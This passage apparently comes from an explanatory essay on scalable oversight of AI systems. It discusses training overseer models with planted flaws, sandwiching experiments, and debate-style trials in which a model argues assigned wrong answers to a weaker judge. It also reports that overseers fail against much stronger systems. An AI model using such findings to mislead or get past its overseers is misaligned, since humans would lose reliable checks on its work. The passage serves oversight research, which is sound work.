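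Planted flaws need the least expert time, because the developer already knows where the flaw is. They also let the developer reward the overseer only when it flags the damaged version and passes the original, so an overseer that flags 10% of hard solutions at random is rewarded for only 9% of pairs. Adding harmless edits, as Dycke and Gurevych did in their experiment, could keep the overseer from simply detecting that someone has changed the text. Making the flaws realistic is harder, and the mistakes inserted in Tang and colleagues' experiment fell short in this respect.

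Training the overseer with planted flaws and expert grading of its own reviews therefore looks like a better main method than imitation. Imitation may still be useful for teaching the format of a review, or when the overseer passes the test of whether it can follow one.

### Testing overseers on work they can't check

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes a way to study this problem called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Sandwiching uses a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only judge the result at the end.

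In a simplified trial with exam questions, people answered 57% correctly alone and 75% with a chatbot that scored at most 66% by itself. But when the group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they couldn't check them.

An overseer trained on expert reviews has already had the experts' help, so a fair test would use a field absent from its training and bring in experts only to grade its verdicts. The test also needs enough wrong answers that an overseer can't score well by passing everything. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes experiments in which a model argues for an answer to a weaker judge, and the researchers assign it the wrong answer half the time. A judge that always trusts the model therefore scores 50%, compared with 90% for passing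 everything in the example above. Judges did worse in this setting than when two models argued for opposing answers.

The capability gap between overseer and author also matters. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) summarizes a study of four oversight games, including debate and finding hidden flaws in code. Even when the researchers chained several overseers, success rates fell below 52% against a system rated 400 Elo points stronger. Good results against weak authors therefore don't show that an overseer will work on strong ones.

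Expert labels remain necessary for such tests. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction of its verdicts can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. In the example, experts would have to check about 200 of the hard solutions to find 20 flawed ones, and the overseer would have flagged about two of those. A developer who planted flaws could start with 20 flawed solutions.

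Measuring whether an overseer's critiques help the author isn't enough. In the weak-critic experiments by Jin and colleagues, the strong model kept most of its gain on instruction-following questions when the team attached one randomly chosen critique per question to all 16 answers. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on the critique being written for the answer it was attached to.
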